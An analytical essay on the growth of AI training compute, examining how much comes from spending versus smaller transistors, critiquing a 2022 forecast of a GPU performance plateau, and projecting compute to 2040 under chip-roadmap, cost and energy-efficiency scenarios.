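Spending on the largest data centres is still growing quickly, but more slowly than spending on frontier training. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the biggest cloud companies' AI investment at nearly $700 billion for 2026. Some of that pays for leases, power contracts and maintenance instead of new chips. Epoch AI estimated in May that these companies' capital spending was growing about 70% a year, and that total AI investment was approaching an annual rate of $1 trillion.

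Leading developers have increased their own spending faster than that. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending is growing 4× a year, and OpenAI's is growing 3×.

Estimated spending on AI chips tripled from $39 billion in 2023 to $120 billion in 2024, then grew 1.6× to $196 billion in 2025. The computing capacity of the chips sold each quarter grew about 6× in 2023 and has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Growth may have slowed further in 2026, but the change is not statistically significant, and Nvidia had not reported any Rubin sales by July. If capacity grows 2.5× a year and price-performance improves 1.49× a year, spending must be growing about 1.7× a year, close to the 70% growth in cloud companies' spending.

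Frontier developers could increase their compute faster than the chip supply grew because they started with a small share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15 to 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute grew 4× a year and the world's grew 3×, their share would rise from 20% to around 80% in five years. After that, their compute could not grow much faster than the supply.

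Limits on borrowing seem unlikely to stop them sooner. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's expansion, including $34.5 billion for leased Google chips. Investors arranged much of it before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply in 2026. However, lenders were not relying only on Anthropic's prospects, because the chip designer Broadcom agreed to cover some of the losses if Anthropic stopped paying, and Google gave similar support for the data centres.

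### The transistor share

The thousandfold gain from Nvidia's K20X to the H100 gives two rates for smaller transistors over a decade. Dally's process factor of 2.5, which is a gain in performance per watt, works out to 1.10× a year. Transistor density rose at most 7.8-fold, or 1.23× a year. As log shares of the growth in training compute, these rates give:

log 1.096 / log 4.17 = 6%

log 1.228 / log 4.17 = 14%

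The table uses both estimates of compute growth and adds two more generous ways to credit transistors.

| What we credit to smaller transistors | Gain per year | Share of 4.2× growth | Share of 5× growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance per watt (Dally) | 1.10× | 6% | 6% |
| Density | 1.23× | 14% | 13% |
| Density and clock speed | 1.34× | 20% | 18% |
| All growth in chip speed | 1.41× | 24% | 21% |

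A reasonable estimate is 6 to 14%. The low end applies to a developer with a fixed power supply, who benefits from a new node only through the energy it saves. Power matters more as clusters grow. Pilz and colleagues found that each year the power needs of leading systems doubled, while performance per watt rose only 1.34×. The high end applies to a developer who can get more power but wants as much computing as possible from each die.

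Both figures assume that the gains from 2012 to 2022 continued at the same rate in the chips developers trained on. Density has probably grown more slowly since then. The 2.1-fold rise in transistors per compute die from the H100 to Rubin is about 1.20× a year, even counting the transistors on Rubin's communication dies. TSMC advertises that each of its next major steps will increase logic density only about 1.2-fold. If one such step came every two years, density would grow 1.10× a year and its share would fall to about 6%.

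The 14% also leaves out gains from tensor cores and other circuits that might not have fitted on an older node. Crediting those gains to smaller transistors would raise the 14%, but not above the total share from faster chips, which is 24% using Epoch AI's growth rate and 33% using the 1.6× rate that Pilz and colleagues found.

That ceiling applies only if better chips had no effect on spending. Axios describes AI computing as a case of the Jevons paradox, in which people spend more in total on a resource as it becomes cheaper to use. If cheaper computing led developers to buy more chips, some of the growth in spending depended on better transistors. These data don't show how large that effect was.

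Slower growth in compute would raise the transistor share even if transistors improved no faster. If run length stopped growing and training compute grew 3.6× a year, the share would be 7 to 16%. For the world's new AI computing capacity, which grows 2.5× a year, the share is 10 to 22%.

The share could be much smaller when measured per dollar. Price-performance more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, even though Nvidia's process node barely changed, and Bajarin estimates that transistors no longer get cheaper with new nodes.

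## The 2022 forecast that graphics chips would stop improving between 2027 and 2035

In Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu predicted that GPUs made from today's kind of transistor would stop getting faster between 2027 and 2035, once transistors could shrink no further. This forecast gives smaller transistors a much larger role than a 6 to 14% share of compute growth would suggest. They expected top speed to level off at 100 to 1,000 trillion operations a second in ordinary FP32 arithmetic, without tensor cores. AMD released a chip above the bottom of that range in 2023.

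### A model with two variables

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu used data on 1,948 GPUs from 2006 to 2021. According to Epoch AI, most were general graphics cards that developers rarely use to train AI models. The two researchers started with 21 features that might explain a GPU's speed. They kept those that correlated with speed, changed steadily over time and could plausibly cause speed to rise. They dropped transistor count because they considered it a consequence of smaller transistors. Six features passed, and two went into the final model:

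log₁₀(FLOP/s) = 10.067 + 0.919 × log₁₀(number of cores) − 0.397 × log₁₀(process size)

A core is one of the GPU's ordinary arithmetic units, and process size is the number of nanometres in the node's name. Under this formula, doubling the cores raises speed by 89%, and halving the process size raises it by a further 32%.

Nvidia's K20X has 2,688 cores on a 28 nm node, so the formula gives 4.4 trillion operations a second, close to the actual 3.94 trillion. The formula is less accurate for the H100, which came out after the data ended. With about 16,900 cores at 5 nm, the H100 has a predicted speed of 47 trillion, but its actual speed is 67 trillion.

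### What the fit shows about cause

The table compares several versions of the model. The r² value is the share of the variation in speed (on a log scale) that the variables explain. The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, falls as the fit improves and rises as variables are added, so lower is better.

| Variables | r² | BIC |
|---|---|---|
| Process size | 0.508 | 2,708 |
| Cores | 0.936 | −1,281 |
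| Cores and clock speed | 0.947 | −1,218 |
| Cores and process size | 0.950 | −1,753 |
| All six features | 0.968 | −1,665 |

The r² of 0.95 is unsurprising because peak speed is the number of cores times twice the clock speed. The number of cores therefore predicts speed almost by definition, whatever made room for the cores. Process size adds only 1.4 percentage points, perhaps because GPUs on newer nodes had faster clocks.

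The BIC scores are also weaker evidence than they seem, because scores are comparable only when they come from the same data. Only about half the GPUs had a recorded clock speed, so the versions that include clock speed use data from fewer chips.

In the full dataset, the number of cores doubled every 2.7 years and process size halved every 4.8 years. Together these trends imply that speed grew 34% a year. On a log scale, 80% of that growth came from more cores and 20% directly from process size. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu call smaller transistors "arguably the dominant" driver of GPU progress, which is true only if smaller transistors also account for most of the added cores. They probably account for much of the increase, but larger dies made room for cores too. The researchers warn against interpreting the coefficients as causal effects, because core count and process size are correlated.

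### Why each path bends twice

To turn the formula into a forecast with an end date, Hobbhahn and Besiroglu added two limits.

One is the size of the smallest possible transistor. The researchers collected published estimates, but these describe different parts of a transistor. The atoms in a silicon crystal repeat about every 0.5 nm, a laboratory prototype had a fin (the raised strip that carries the current) 0.7 nm wide, the insulator under the gate must be about 1.3 nm thick, and one paper put the shortest practical gate at 3 nm. They treated the limit as uncertain, with a median of 1.5 nm and almost all the probability between 0.7 and 3 nm.

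The other limit is the number of transistors a core needs. The GPU with the fewest transistors per core in the data had 600,000, and the lowest figure among GPUs used in large AI experiments was about 2.4 million. The distribution for this limit has a median of 1.35 million.

The researchers then simulated 1,000 paths, drawing new values for both limits each time. Every path has three stages:

1. Transistors shrink and the number of cores grows, as in the past.
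2. Transistors reach their minimum size. Designers keep adding cores by using fewer transistors for each one.
3. Cores reach their minimum size too, and speed stops rising.

Growth slows only from 34% to 27% a year at the first bend, using the trends for all GPUs, because process size has a small direct effect in the formula. Growth falls to zero at the second bend. For leading GPUs, the median dates of the two bends are 2030 and 2033.

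These dates depend heavily on the assumed size limit. At the historical rate, process size would take about ten years to fall from 3 to 0.7 nm.

The predicted ceiling is based partly on past growth, as well as on physics. When Hobbhahn and Besiroglu ran the model for typical GPUs instead of leading ones, the limits arrived in 2034 and 2039, and speed levelled off at 300 to 5,000 trillion operations a second. They point out that the ceiling should be the same for both groups. It came out higher for typical GPUs because their speed had been doubling every 2.34 years, compared with 2.69 years for leading ones. The researchers trust the forecast for leading GPUs more.

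### The forecast against later chips

The speeds below come from Epoch AI's list of machine-learning hardware, which does not include the number of dies.

| Chip | Released | Compute dies | FP32, trillion operations a second | 16-bit matrix arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | September 2022 | 1 | 67 | 990 |
| Nvidia L40 | October 2022 | 1 | 91 | 180 |
| AMD MI325X | October 2024 | 8 | 160 | 1,300 |
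| Nvidia Blackwell Ultra | August 2025 | 2 | 80 | 2,500 |

The MI325X is 1.6 times as fast as the bottom of the predicted range for maximum speed, and AMD's MI300X had already reached the same speed in December 2023. Chips therefore entered that range more than six years before transistors were predicted to stop shrinking, and TSMC still plans new nodes.

A chip at 160 trillion does not refute the forecast, because the range describes where speed might level off. It rules out only the paths that end below 160 trillion. If speed doubled every 2.69 years from the MI325X onward, it would reach 1,000 trillion in late 2031, inside the predicted window. The forecast's main claim, that growth will stop by 2035, is still untested.

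The comparison also depends on what counts as one GPU. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu assumed that GPUs would stay about the same size, but the MI325X and Blackwell Ultra each join several dies. Dividing the MI325X's speed by its eight compute dies would be too harsh, because each is much smaller than the H100's die. Blackwell Ultra allows a fairer comparison because each of its two dies is about as large as the H100's. Each die performs 40 trillion FP32 operations a second, well below the H100's 67 trillion. Nvidia's fastest single-die chips on the list, the L40 and a related workstation card, reach 91 trillion, just short of the predicted range.

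The highest FP32 figure on the list, 260 trillion, belongs to the BR100, which the Chinese company Biren introduced in August 2022. It is a doubtful counterexample to the forecast, which excludes matrix circuits. The BR100's speed doubles from FP32 to TF32 and again from TF32 to 16-bit numbers, which suggests that even its FP32 figure comes from those circuits.

AI chips have also moved away from the model's second stage, in which each core uses fewer transistors. In the original data, cores and transistors both doubled about every 2.7 years, so the ratio barely changed. But the K20X has 2.6 million transistors per core, and the H100 has 4.7 million. Blackwell Ultra has about 10 million, if it runs at the GB200's clock speed of 1.9 GHz. Nvidia has put the extra transistors into tensor cores, on-chip memory and other circuits. Reaching 1.35 million per core would mean removing most of these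 circuits, which would make the chip worse at AI.

### Objections and the authors' replies

A reader of the summary of *Predicting GPU Performance* on the forum LessWrong objected that process size is a made-up number and that the model should use transistor density instead. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu had already acknowledged the problem in an appendix, where they wrote that process size closely tracks a transistor's smallest real dimension and that they expected using it in place of that dimension to cause only some error.

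The error may be large because the model applies a physical size limit to node names, which are only labels. The name of TSMC's A14 node, planned for 2028, stands for 1.4 nm, which is below the model's median limit. Yet even at the 5 nm node, gates were 48 nm apart. Atomic limits on a fin or an insulator do not determine how closely whole transistors can fit together, so the 2030 date for the first bend has little physical basis.

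The model has no separate variable for die size. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu argue that the number of cores already accounts for it, because the number of cores grew faster than transistor area shrank. They say process size halved every 4.76 years and its square every 3.23 years, but the second figure should be 2.38 years, half the first. At that rate, transistor area shrank faster than the number of cores grew, so their argument fails. The correction also supports the objection that node names are not real lengths. If they were, density would have doubled every 2.38 years, but the number of transistors per GPU doubled only every 2.68 years, even though dies were getting larger.

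They also argue that larger dies would raise the performance limit only modestly. They cite Pollack's rule, under which performance rises with the square root of a processor's complexity, so ten times the area would give about 3.2 times the speed. That rule describes making a single core more complex. A GPU with ten times the area can hold ten times as many cores, as the researchers note elsewhere, and their formula then gives 8.3 times the speed.

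Their third reply is stronger. A larger GPU costs more, so it does not necessarily provide more computing per dollar.

The model leaves out chips with several layers of transistors, which Hobbhahn and Besiroglu list as a limitation. They doubt that a new approach will simply take over when shrinking ends, because the industry has invested heavily in today's transistors and smaller transistors would help stacked chips too. The model also has no explicit limit on heat. One of the authors told readers that they had looked into cooling and found no clear consensus.

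For AI, the forecast's most serious omission is tensor cores and short number formats. Between the H100 and Blackwell Ultra, FP32 speed rose by only 19%, while 16-bit tensor-core speed rose 2.5-fold. Blackwell Ultra is 31 times as fast in 16-bit matrix arithmetic as in ordinary FP32, so FP32 speed could level off without much effect on training. When asked about specialised hardware, one author considered a thousandfold gain plausible from CPUs to GPUs, but not from GPUs to more specialised chips such as Google's TPUs.

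In the same discussion, the author expected progress to "slow down a bit" over the next decade rather than stop. The predicted halt is best read as what would happen if designers could improve only the model's two variables.

### Two other estimates of the room left

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu cite two earlier estimates of how far chips could still improve. They describe the first, made in 2021 by a writer called Veedrac, as a 20- to 100-fold gain in transistor density, but Veedrac treats 20 and 100 as separate gains that multiply.

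The factor of 20 is for an ordinary flat chip. Nvidia's GPUs of 2020 had about 50 million transistors per square millimetre, and an industry roadmap implied about 1 billion by 2028.

The factor of 100 starts from a chip that nobody has built, with 100 layers of these denser transistors in a block 4 mm high. Each layer would be 40 micrometres thick, so most of the block would be silicon without transistors. If each transistor instead needed only as much height as width, and wiring and power connections took up ten times that space, the block could hold 100 times as many transistors. Multiplying the gains from density, stacking and thinner layers (20 × 100 × 100) gives 200,000 times as many transistors per square millimetre of the chip's footprint.

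Even the 20-fold gain now looks out of reach by 2028. Nvidia's Rubin has roughly 200 million transistors per square millimetre, counting those on its communication dies, which is four times the 2020 level. Density would have to rise another fivefold in two years, but TSMC advertises a gain of only about 1.2-fold for each of its next major steps. Veedrac also acknowledged omitting energy efficiency. Without large energy savings or much better cooling, a chip with 20 times the 2020 density could not run all its transistors at once.

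The second estimate is about price. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra forecast when developers could afford enough computing to train an AI that would transform the economy. According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, Cotra assumed that the number of operations a dollar buys would double every 2.5 years and level off by 2100, after rising about a millionfold. Cotra considered this probably the least informed part of the forecast, but did sketch how prices could improve 144-fold in the first 20 years or so:

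| Source of the gain | Factor | Log share |
|---|---|---|
| More efficient transistors | 3× | 22% |
| Designs for deep learning, including shorter number formats | 6× | 36% |
| Spreading research costs over more chips | 2× | 14% |
| Spreading a chip's price over a longer working life | 2× | 14% |
| Economies of scale and further specialisation | 2× | 14% |

Doubling every 2.5 years would give a 256-fold increase in 20 years, so the breakdown falls a little short of the assumed trend. It also does not account for a factor of about 7,000 in later decades. Transistors make up a larger share of this total than of growth in training compute because this total excludes growth in spending. Two of the other factors apply only once progress slows, because manufacturers can then sell a design for longer and owners have less reason to replace their chips.

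Veedrac's factor of 20 and Cotra's factor of three for transistors don't necessarily conflict, because Veedrac measures how many transistors fit in an area and Cotra measures how much more efficient they become. From the K20X to the H100, the number of transistors per unit of area rose 7.6-fold, while their efficiency rose 2.5-fold by Dally's estimate.

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu leave out the price of the GPU when they convert their ceiling to operations per dollar. They report 10²² to 10²³, which seems close to Cotra's ceiling because her inputs allow at most 10²⁴. But a chip that performs 10¹⁴ operations a second performs about 10²² in three years, so their figures are operations per GPU. For a $1,000 GPU, their ceiling would be 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ operations per dollar, at least 10,000 times lower than Cotra's.

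Cotra's assumed rate of improvement has held up well so far. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price performance* found that performance per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years across 470 GPUs from 2006 to 2021, and every 2.07 years for models commonly used in AI research. However, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that John Crox checked Cotra's wider forecast against Epoch AI's data in 2025 and found that it underestimated the growth of effective compute, which combines hardware prices, spending and better algorithms. Hardware prices probably explain little of that error, because Cotra's rate is equivalent to 1.32× a year, close to the long-term trend of 1.35×.

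## What a plateau in the 2030s would do to training compute

In the 2022 forecast, GPUs stop getting faster once transistors stop shrinking. Training compute growth would slow much less, because most of it comes from other sources. If transistor progress stopped in 2032 and developers lost only the gains projected in current roadmaps, training compute in 2040 would be about half what it would otherwise have been. A slowdown in spending would reduce it far more. It would also worsen the effect of a transistor plateau, because developers would need longer to make up the loss.

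### Shrinking may end before density stops rising

The Belgian research centre imec develops manufacturing methods with chipmakers and publishes a roadmap of future nodes. The May 2026 version runs from today's N2 node to A2 in about 2041. Designers build logic from standard cells, small blocks that each do one simple job (Always Be Curious, *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation*, 2026). A cell's width depends mainly on the gate pitch, the smallest distance from one transistor gate to the next. Multiplying the gate pitch by the cell's height gives a measure of the area logic needs. The later dates and sizes below come from TrendForce's *imec Roadmap Extends to A3 by 2038* (2026).

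| Node | Date | Gate pitch | Cell height | Density relative to N2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | 2026 | 48 nm | 132 nm | 1.0× |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 nm | 115 nm | 1.2× |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 42 nm | 64 nm | 2.4× |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 nm | 50 nm | 3.2× |

Density would therefore rise 1.10× a year from 2026 to 2038, which on a log scale is less than half the yearly gain of the decade before the H100. Most of this rise does not come from packing gates closer together. The gate pitch falls by only 19% in twelve years, and it stays at about 42 nm from the A10 node of around 2030 until A5. In the 2022 forecast of an older industry roadmap, the IRDS, the gate pitch similarly falls from 48 nm to only 38 nm by 2037 (cited in Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023, *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*).

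Cells mainly get shorter. Their height depends on how many wires run across them, which engineers count in tracks, and on the distance between those wires. An N2 cell has six tracks 22 nm apart, which gives 132 nm. If an A3 cell has three tracks, they must be about 17 nm apart. The density gain then splits into three factors:

3.25 = 1.23 (closer gates) × 1.32 (closer wires) × 2 (fewer tracks)

On a log scale, smaller dimensions account for 41% of the gain and fewer tracks for 59%. Shrinking alone would raise density by only 1.04× a year. Transistors could therefore stop shrinking around 2030 and density could still rise for years, if chipmakers find a way to make cells with fewer tracks.

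### Stacked transistors keep slipping

Logic circuits need two types of transistor, n-type and p-type, which sit side by side on today's chips. The complementary field-effect transistor, or CFET, stacks one on top of the other. Intel's experiments suggest that stacking them could shrink logic circuits by 30 to 50%, according to Always Be Curious.

The expected date for CFETs has moved later repeatedly. Tom's Hardware's *Imec Reveals Sub-1nm Transistor Roadmap, 3D-Stacked CMOS 2.0 Plans* describes an earlier imec roadmap that had CFETs arriving in 2028. By mid-2026 imec expected them at the A7 node in about 2033. In November its chief executive, Patrick Vandenameele, said commercial use would have to wait until the A5 generation in 2036, according to *跟韬定律一个方向！芯片上下堆叠，商用要等到2036年* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. No manufacturer has announced a date for mass production, and TSMC's published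 demonstration is a test circuit of about 1,000 transistors.

It is unclear how A7 would reach its planned density without CFETs. imec's *CFET technology moving forward, backed by integration efforts and DTCO studies* states that today's most advanced transistors can scale down to A10. One option for A7 is to split a chip into layers, each made on the process that suits it best. But Semiconductor Engineering's *CMOS 2.0* explains that manufacturers must align every layer precisely, bond it without gaps and check it before adding the next, or faults will accumulate.

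IBM is working on a different stacked design, NanoStack, which it hopes to bring to production in five years at the earliest. TechInsights' *IBM’s NanoStack Transformational or just another CFET* reports twice the density of the 2 nm device that IBM showed in 2021, with 50% more performance or 70% better energy efficiency. Doubling density in five years is 1.15× a year, which is faster than imec's roadmap, but both devices are research demonstrations.

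Stacking also improves energy use less than density. Farokhnejad, Zografos and colleagues project in *Double-Row CFET* (2024) that one version could cut area by about 40% and power by about 12%. A chip filled with these circuits would produce 0.88 / 0.60 = 1.47 times as much heat per square millimetre at the same clock speed. According to SemiWiki, imec estimates that CFETs combined with power lines on the back of the chip could cut power by 20 to 40%. Even then, heat per square millimetre would not fall if area shrank by 40%.

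The effect on cost looks more favourable. TechInsights' *CFETs Stack Transistors Vertically* gives a possible density gain of 50% and cites imec's estimate that the extra layers add about 14% to cost. If both are right, a transistor would become about 24% cheaper, which would break from the recent trend. The estimate deserves some scepticism because it was made before anyone had built a factory for the process.

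TSMC's plans extend only to 2029 and are slower than imec's roadmap. TSMC first announced that A14 would have over 20% more logic density than N2. In July 2026 the company put the gain at nearly 20%, with 10 to 15% more speed or 25 to 30% less power (TrendForce, *TSMC A14 Validation Nears 90% of Target*, 2026). The newest figures are 14% more speed or 23% less power, but they compare A14 with N2P, an improved version of N2 (Shilov, *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design*, 2026).

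A13 follows in 2029, with every length 3% shorter than on A14, which cuts area by about 6% (0.97² ≈ 0.94). TSMC (2026) plans another variant for the same year, A12, with power lines on the back of the chip. From N2's start in late 2025 to A13, density rises about 1.28×, or roughly 1.07× a year.

A plateau should be visible well in advance. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in July that it now takes five to seven years to develop a node like A14, build the factories and reach high volume. Any node that will supply large numbers of AI chips in 2032 should therefore already be in development, or enter it by 2027.

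### A projection from 2032 to 2040

A simple projection needs only two growth rates:

growth in training compute = (spending growth × chip improvement)^years

Spending means the value of the chips in use, as before, and chip improvement means growth in performance per dollar. The inputs are assumptions, chosen to show how the factors interact:

- **Spending** grows 1.2× a year, or 4.3-fold in eight years.
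- **Chips** improve 1.4× a year while transistor progress continues. Epoch AI's long-term trend is 1.35× and its recent one 1.49×.
- **Run length and utilisation** stay the same, since both are close to their limits.
- **New nodes** contribute either 1.10× or 1.23× a year, the rates from the K20X and H100 for performance per watt and for density.

With continued progress, compute grows 1.2 × 1.4 = 1.68× a year, or 63× over eight years. To remove the contribution of new nodes, we divide the 1.4 by 1.10 or 1.23. In the second row, we remove only the 1.04× that comes from shrinking on imec's roadmap.

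| What happens in 2032 | Chip improvement per year | Compute growth per year | Growth from 2032 to 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress continues | 1.40× | 1.68× | 63× |
| Shrinking ends, density still rises | 1.34× | 1.61× | 46× |
| Node contribution of 1.10× ends | 1.27× | 1.53× | 30× |
| Node contribution of 1.23× ends | 1.14× | 1.37× | 12× |
| All chip improvement ends | 1.00× | 1.20× | 4.3× |

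The 30-fold row is the more realistic of the two node estimates, because a plateau can take away only progress that would otherwise have happened, and imec's roadmap projects density growth of 1.10× a year in the 2030s, not 1.23×. Dally's rate for performance per watt happens to be the same, so the row applies whether the node's contribution is measured by density or by performance per watt.

Slower density growth may also have reduced chip improvement before any plateau begins. If the other sources of improvement supply 1.4 / 1.23 = 1.14× a year and new nodes add only 1.10×, chips improve 1.25× a year. Over eight years, compute grows 26-fold with node progress and 12-fold without it. The plateau again halves total growth, because 1.10⁸ is 2.1.

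The projection's assumption that performance per dollar rises in proportion to density is a weakness. Bajarin's estimates suggest that a transistor no longer gets cheaper on a new node. But because logic is a small part of an AI chip's cost, a 1.6-fold rise in density would still raise performance per dollar about 1.5-fold if the chip needed no additional memory. If memory must grow in proportion to arithmetic performance, most of that gain disappears, so a plateau would reduce growth in performance per dollar much less.

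The baseline of 1.4× is probably also too high. Part of the past improvement came from using number formats with fewer bits, and 4-bit formats can be halved at most twice more. Larger packages make each chip faster but improve performance per dollar much less. The last row of the table shows the extreme case, in which all these gains stop along with transistor shrinking.

The starting year is also uncertain, because roadmap dates have often slipped. A later plateau would leave less time for the loss to accumulate by 2040.

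| Plateau begins | Growth to 2040 without 1.10× | Growth to 2040 without 1.23× |
|---|---|---|
| 2032 | 30× | 12× |
| 2034 | 36× | 18× |
| 2036 | 43× | 28× |
| 2038 | 52× | 42× |

If the plateau began in 2030 instead, compute in 2040 would be 2.6 times lower than with continued progress, after ten years without the 1.10× annual gain.

### Why slower spending makes the node matter more

The next table repeats the projection with different rates of spending growth. The 1.7× row is close to the recent growth in investment by the large cloud companies, and the 3.5× row uses the growth rate of the cost of frontier training runs.

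| Spending growth per year | Progress continues | Without 1.10× | Without 1.23× | No chip improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15× | 7× | 2.8× | 1× |
| 1.2× | 63× | 30× | 12× | 4.3× |
| 1.7× | 1,030× | 480× | 200× | 70× |
| 3.5× | 330,000× | 155,000× | 63,000× | 22,500× |

In every row, the plateau divides compute in 2040 by 2.1 on the smaller estimate of the node's contribution and by 5.2 on the larger. On these assumptions, a fall in spending growth from 3.5× to 1.2× divides it by about 5,200, a factor about a thousand times as large as the plateau's 5.2.

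However, the scenario in the last row could not happen in today's economy. If the cost of a single training run grew 3.5× a year from Grok 4's $500 million in 2025, it would reach $3.2 trillion by 2032, before the projection begins. Spending growth will almost certainly have slowed by then, whether or not transistors plateau.

As compute growth slows, new nodes account for a larger share of it. A contribution of 1.10× a year from new nodes has a log share of 6% when compute grows 5× a year, and 18% when it grows 1.68×. For a contribution of 1.23×, the share rises from 13% to 40%. If spending stopped growing, the two shares would be 28% and 62%.

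When compute grows 5× a year, a 2.1-fold loss delays developers by less than six months. At 1.68× a year, the same loss delays them by a year and a half, and a 5.2-fold loss delays them by more than three years. Transistors' share of compute growth is low today because spending is growing fast enough to hide their slow progress, so the low share doesn't show that developers could do without that progress once budgets level off.

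### Published projections

Most published projections of AI compute end before a plateau would begin. Epoch AI published the most recent detailed one in May 2026, estimating that OpenAI's compute has grown about 4× a year and the world's about 3×. OpenAI disclosed data-centre capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later. It expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12, capacity will grow 2.5× a year, and compute will grow faster than that because chips will be more efficient.

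The analysis assumes that chips keep becoming about 30% more cost-effective each year, so it doesn't account for a halt in hardware progress. If spending also grew 70% a year, the computing capacity added each year would be about 2.2 times that of the year before (1.7 × 1.3). Epoch AI gives a range of two to three times, partly because the stock of chips roughly tripled in 2025 with similar growth in spending.

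Once frontier developers use most of the world's chips, purchases would have to grow 4 / 1.3 = 3.1× a year to keep up 4× growth. If AI investment were $1 trillion in 2027, which Epoch AI uses as a possible starting point, it would have to reach $3.1 trillion in 2028 and $9.5 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI concludes this would be possible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth. Without the node's 1.10×, purchases would have to grow 3.4× a year instead of 3.1×, which hardly changes the conclusion.

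Even 1.2× annual growth is hard to sustain for long. It would turn $1 trillion in 2027 into $10.7 trillion in 2040. That is roughly a tenth of today's world economy, since Epoch AI equates $1 trillion with almost 1% of gross world product.

Compute would keep growing after investment stopped growing, because developers would add new chips to the ones they already have. In a year when the stock triples, new chips make up two thirds of it by the end. If developers then bought the same amount of computing every year and retired nothing, the stock would grow 1.67× in the first year, 1.4× in the second and 1.29× in the third. This is why Epoch AI expects a slowdown around 2029 rather than a sudden stop.

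### Power may bind before the physical limit

The projection removes only the contribution of new nodes to performance per dollar. But new nodes also save energy. Without further savings, electricity could limit compute even when developers could afford more chips.

Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient conventional chips could ever become. They added the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging the wires between them:

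energy per operation = energy per switch × number of switches + capacitance per metre × wire length × voltage² × number of wires

They then chose a range for each quantity, for arithmetic on 4-bit numbers.

| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules |
| Switches, and wires charged, per operation | 30 to 3,000 |
| Wire capacitance | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads per metre |
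| Average wire length | 12.5 to 190 nm |
| Supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

The lowest energy per switch follows from Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum of about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules for erasing one bit at room temperature. A transistor that stores the bit reliably needs ten to a hundred times as much. The minimum of 30 switches comes from a 4-bit multiplier with about 300 transistors, a tenth of which switch in each cycle. The upper figure includes control circuits and other overheads.

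They drew values at random from these ranges and got a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, with a standard deviation of a factor of five. To compare this with the H100's 16-bit arithmetic, they assumed that energy rises with the square of the number of bits. Under that assumption, the limit is 207 times the H100's efficiency.

Real chips gain less from using fewer bits per number than the square rule implies, so it is safer to compare 4-bit performance directly. Nvidia's Rubin performs about 15 trillion 4-bit operations per joule at its highest power setting, about 310 times below the limit. *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (Rahman, 2024) found that efficiency doubles about every two years. At 40% a year, chips would reach the limit in about 2038 counting from the H100, or about 2043 counting from Rubin. If the estimated limit is off by a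 factor of five, either date moves by about five years.

This limit assumes that transistors continue to shrink far beyond any current roadmap. The shortest wires in the model belong to transistors only 2.5 nm wide. In a plateau, wire length would stay near the top of the range, because Ho and colleagues derived the 190 nm figure from the IRDS forecast of a 38 nm gate pitch. We can put that length into their formula, together with today's wire capacitance, the IRDS voltage of 0.6 volts and a middle value of 300 wires per operation:

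2 × 10⁻¹⁰ × 190 × 10⁻⁹ × 0.6² × 300 = 4.1 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules

Switching adds at most 7% to this. The limit is then about 240 trillion operations per joule, 16 times Rubin's efficiency. If efficiency improved 40% a year until 2032, chips would be within a factor of about two of that limit when the plateau began. Most of the uncertainty comes from the number of wires per operation. The limit would be 1.6 times Rubin's efficiency with 3,000 wires and 160 times with 30.

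Suppose compute grows 30-fold from 2032 to 2040 and energy per operation only halves. Power use would then rise 15-fold, so a developer that used 10 gigawatts in 2032 would need 150 gigawatts in 2040. If efficiency instead improved as fast as performance per dollar, power use would grow only as fast as spending, which is 4.3-fold.

Electricity would also become a large part of the cost of computing. Ho and colleagues calculate that running an H100 for five years at full power costs about $3,000 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a tenth of the chip's $30,000 price in 2023. If chips kept getting 1.4× cheaper per operation each year but used as much energy as before, after eight years the same computing would need about $2,000 of hardware and still $3,000 of electricity. Performance per dollar spent on hardware and electricity together would then rise 6.5-fold instead of 15-fold, and projected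 compute would grow 28-fold instead of 63-fold. Stalled energy efficiency could therefore reduce compute growth about as much as losing the node's 1.10×, even if chip prices followed the old trend.

Spending may also depend on chip progress. If investors responded to slower chip progress by cutting spending growth from 1.2× to 1.1× a year, the 30-fold increase would fall to 15-fold. To compensate and get back to 63-fold, developers would have to raise spending growth to 1.32× a year. Which response is more likely depends on how much revenue additional compute brings in.

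### What a stable node would make cheaper

A plateau would also make chips cheaper in ways that the projection leaves out. The largest saving would probably come from lower profit margins, because rival designers and manufacturers would have time to catch up. If competition cut the ratio of chip spending to component costs from 3.7 to 2, performance per dollar would rise 1.85-fold, nearly enough to cancel the 2.1-fold loss from eight years without new nodes. But competition might reduce margins even if transistors kept improving, and only the additional reduction would be due to the plateau.

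A plateau could make logic wafers cheaper, because a manufacturer that uses the same equipment for a decade can pay it off and keep producing with fewer defects. But logic makes up only about 13% of component cost, so halving the price of a logic die would lower the total by only 6 or 7%. Halving the price of memory, which makes up 63%, would lower it by nearly a third.

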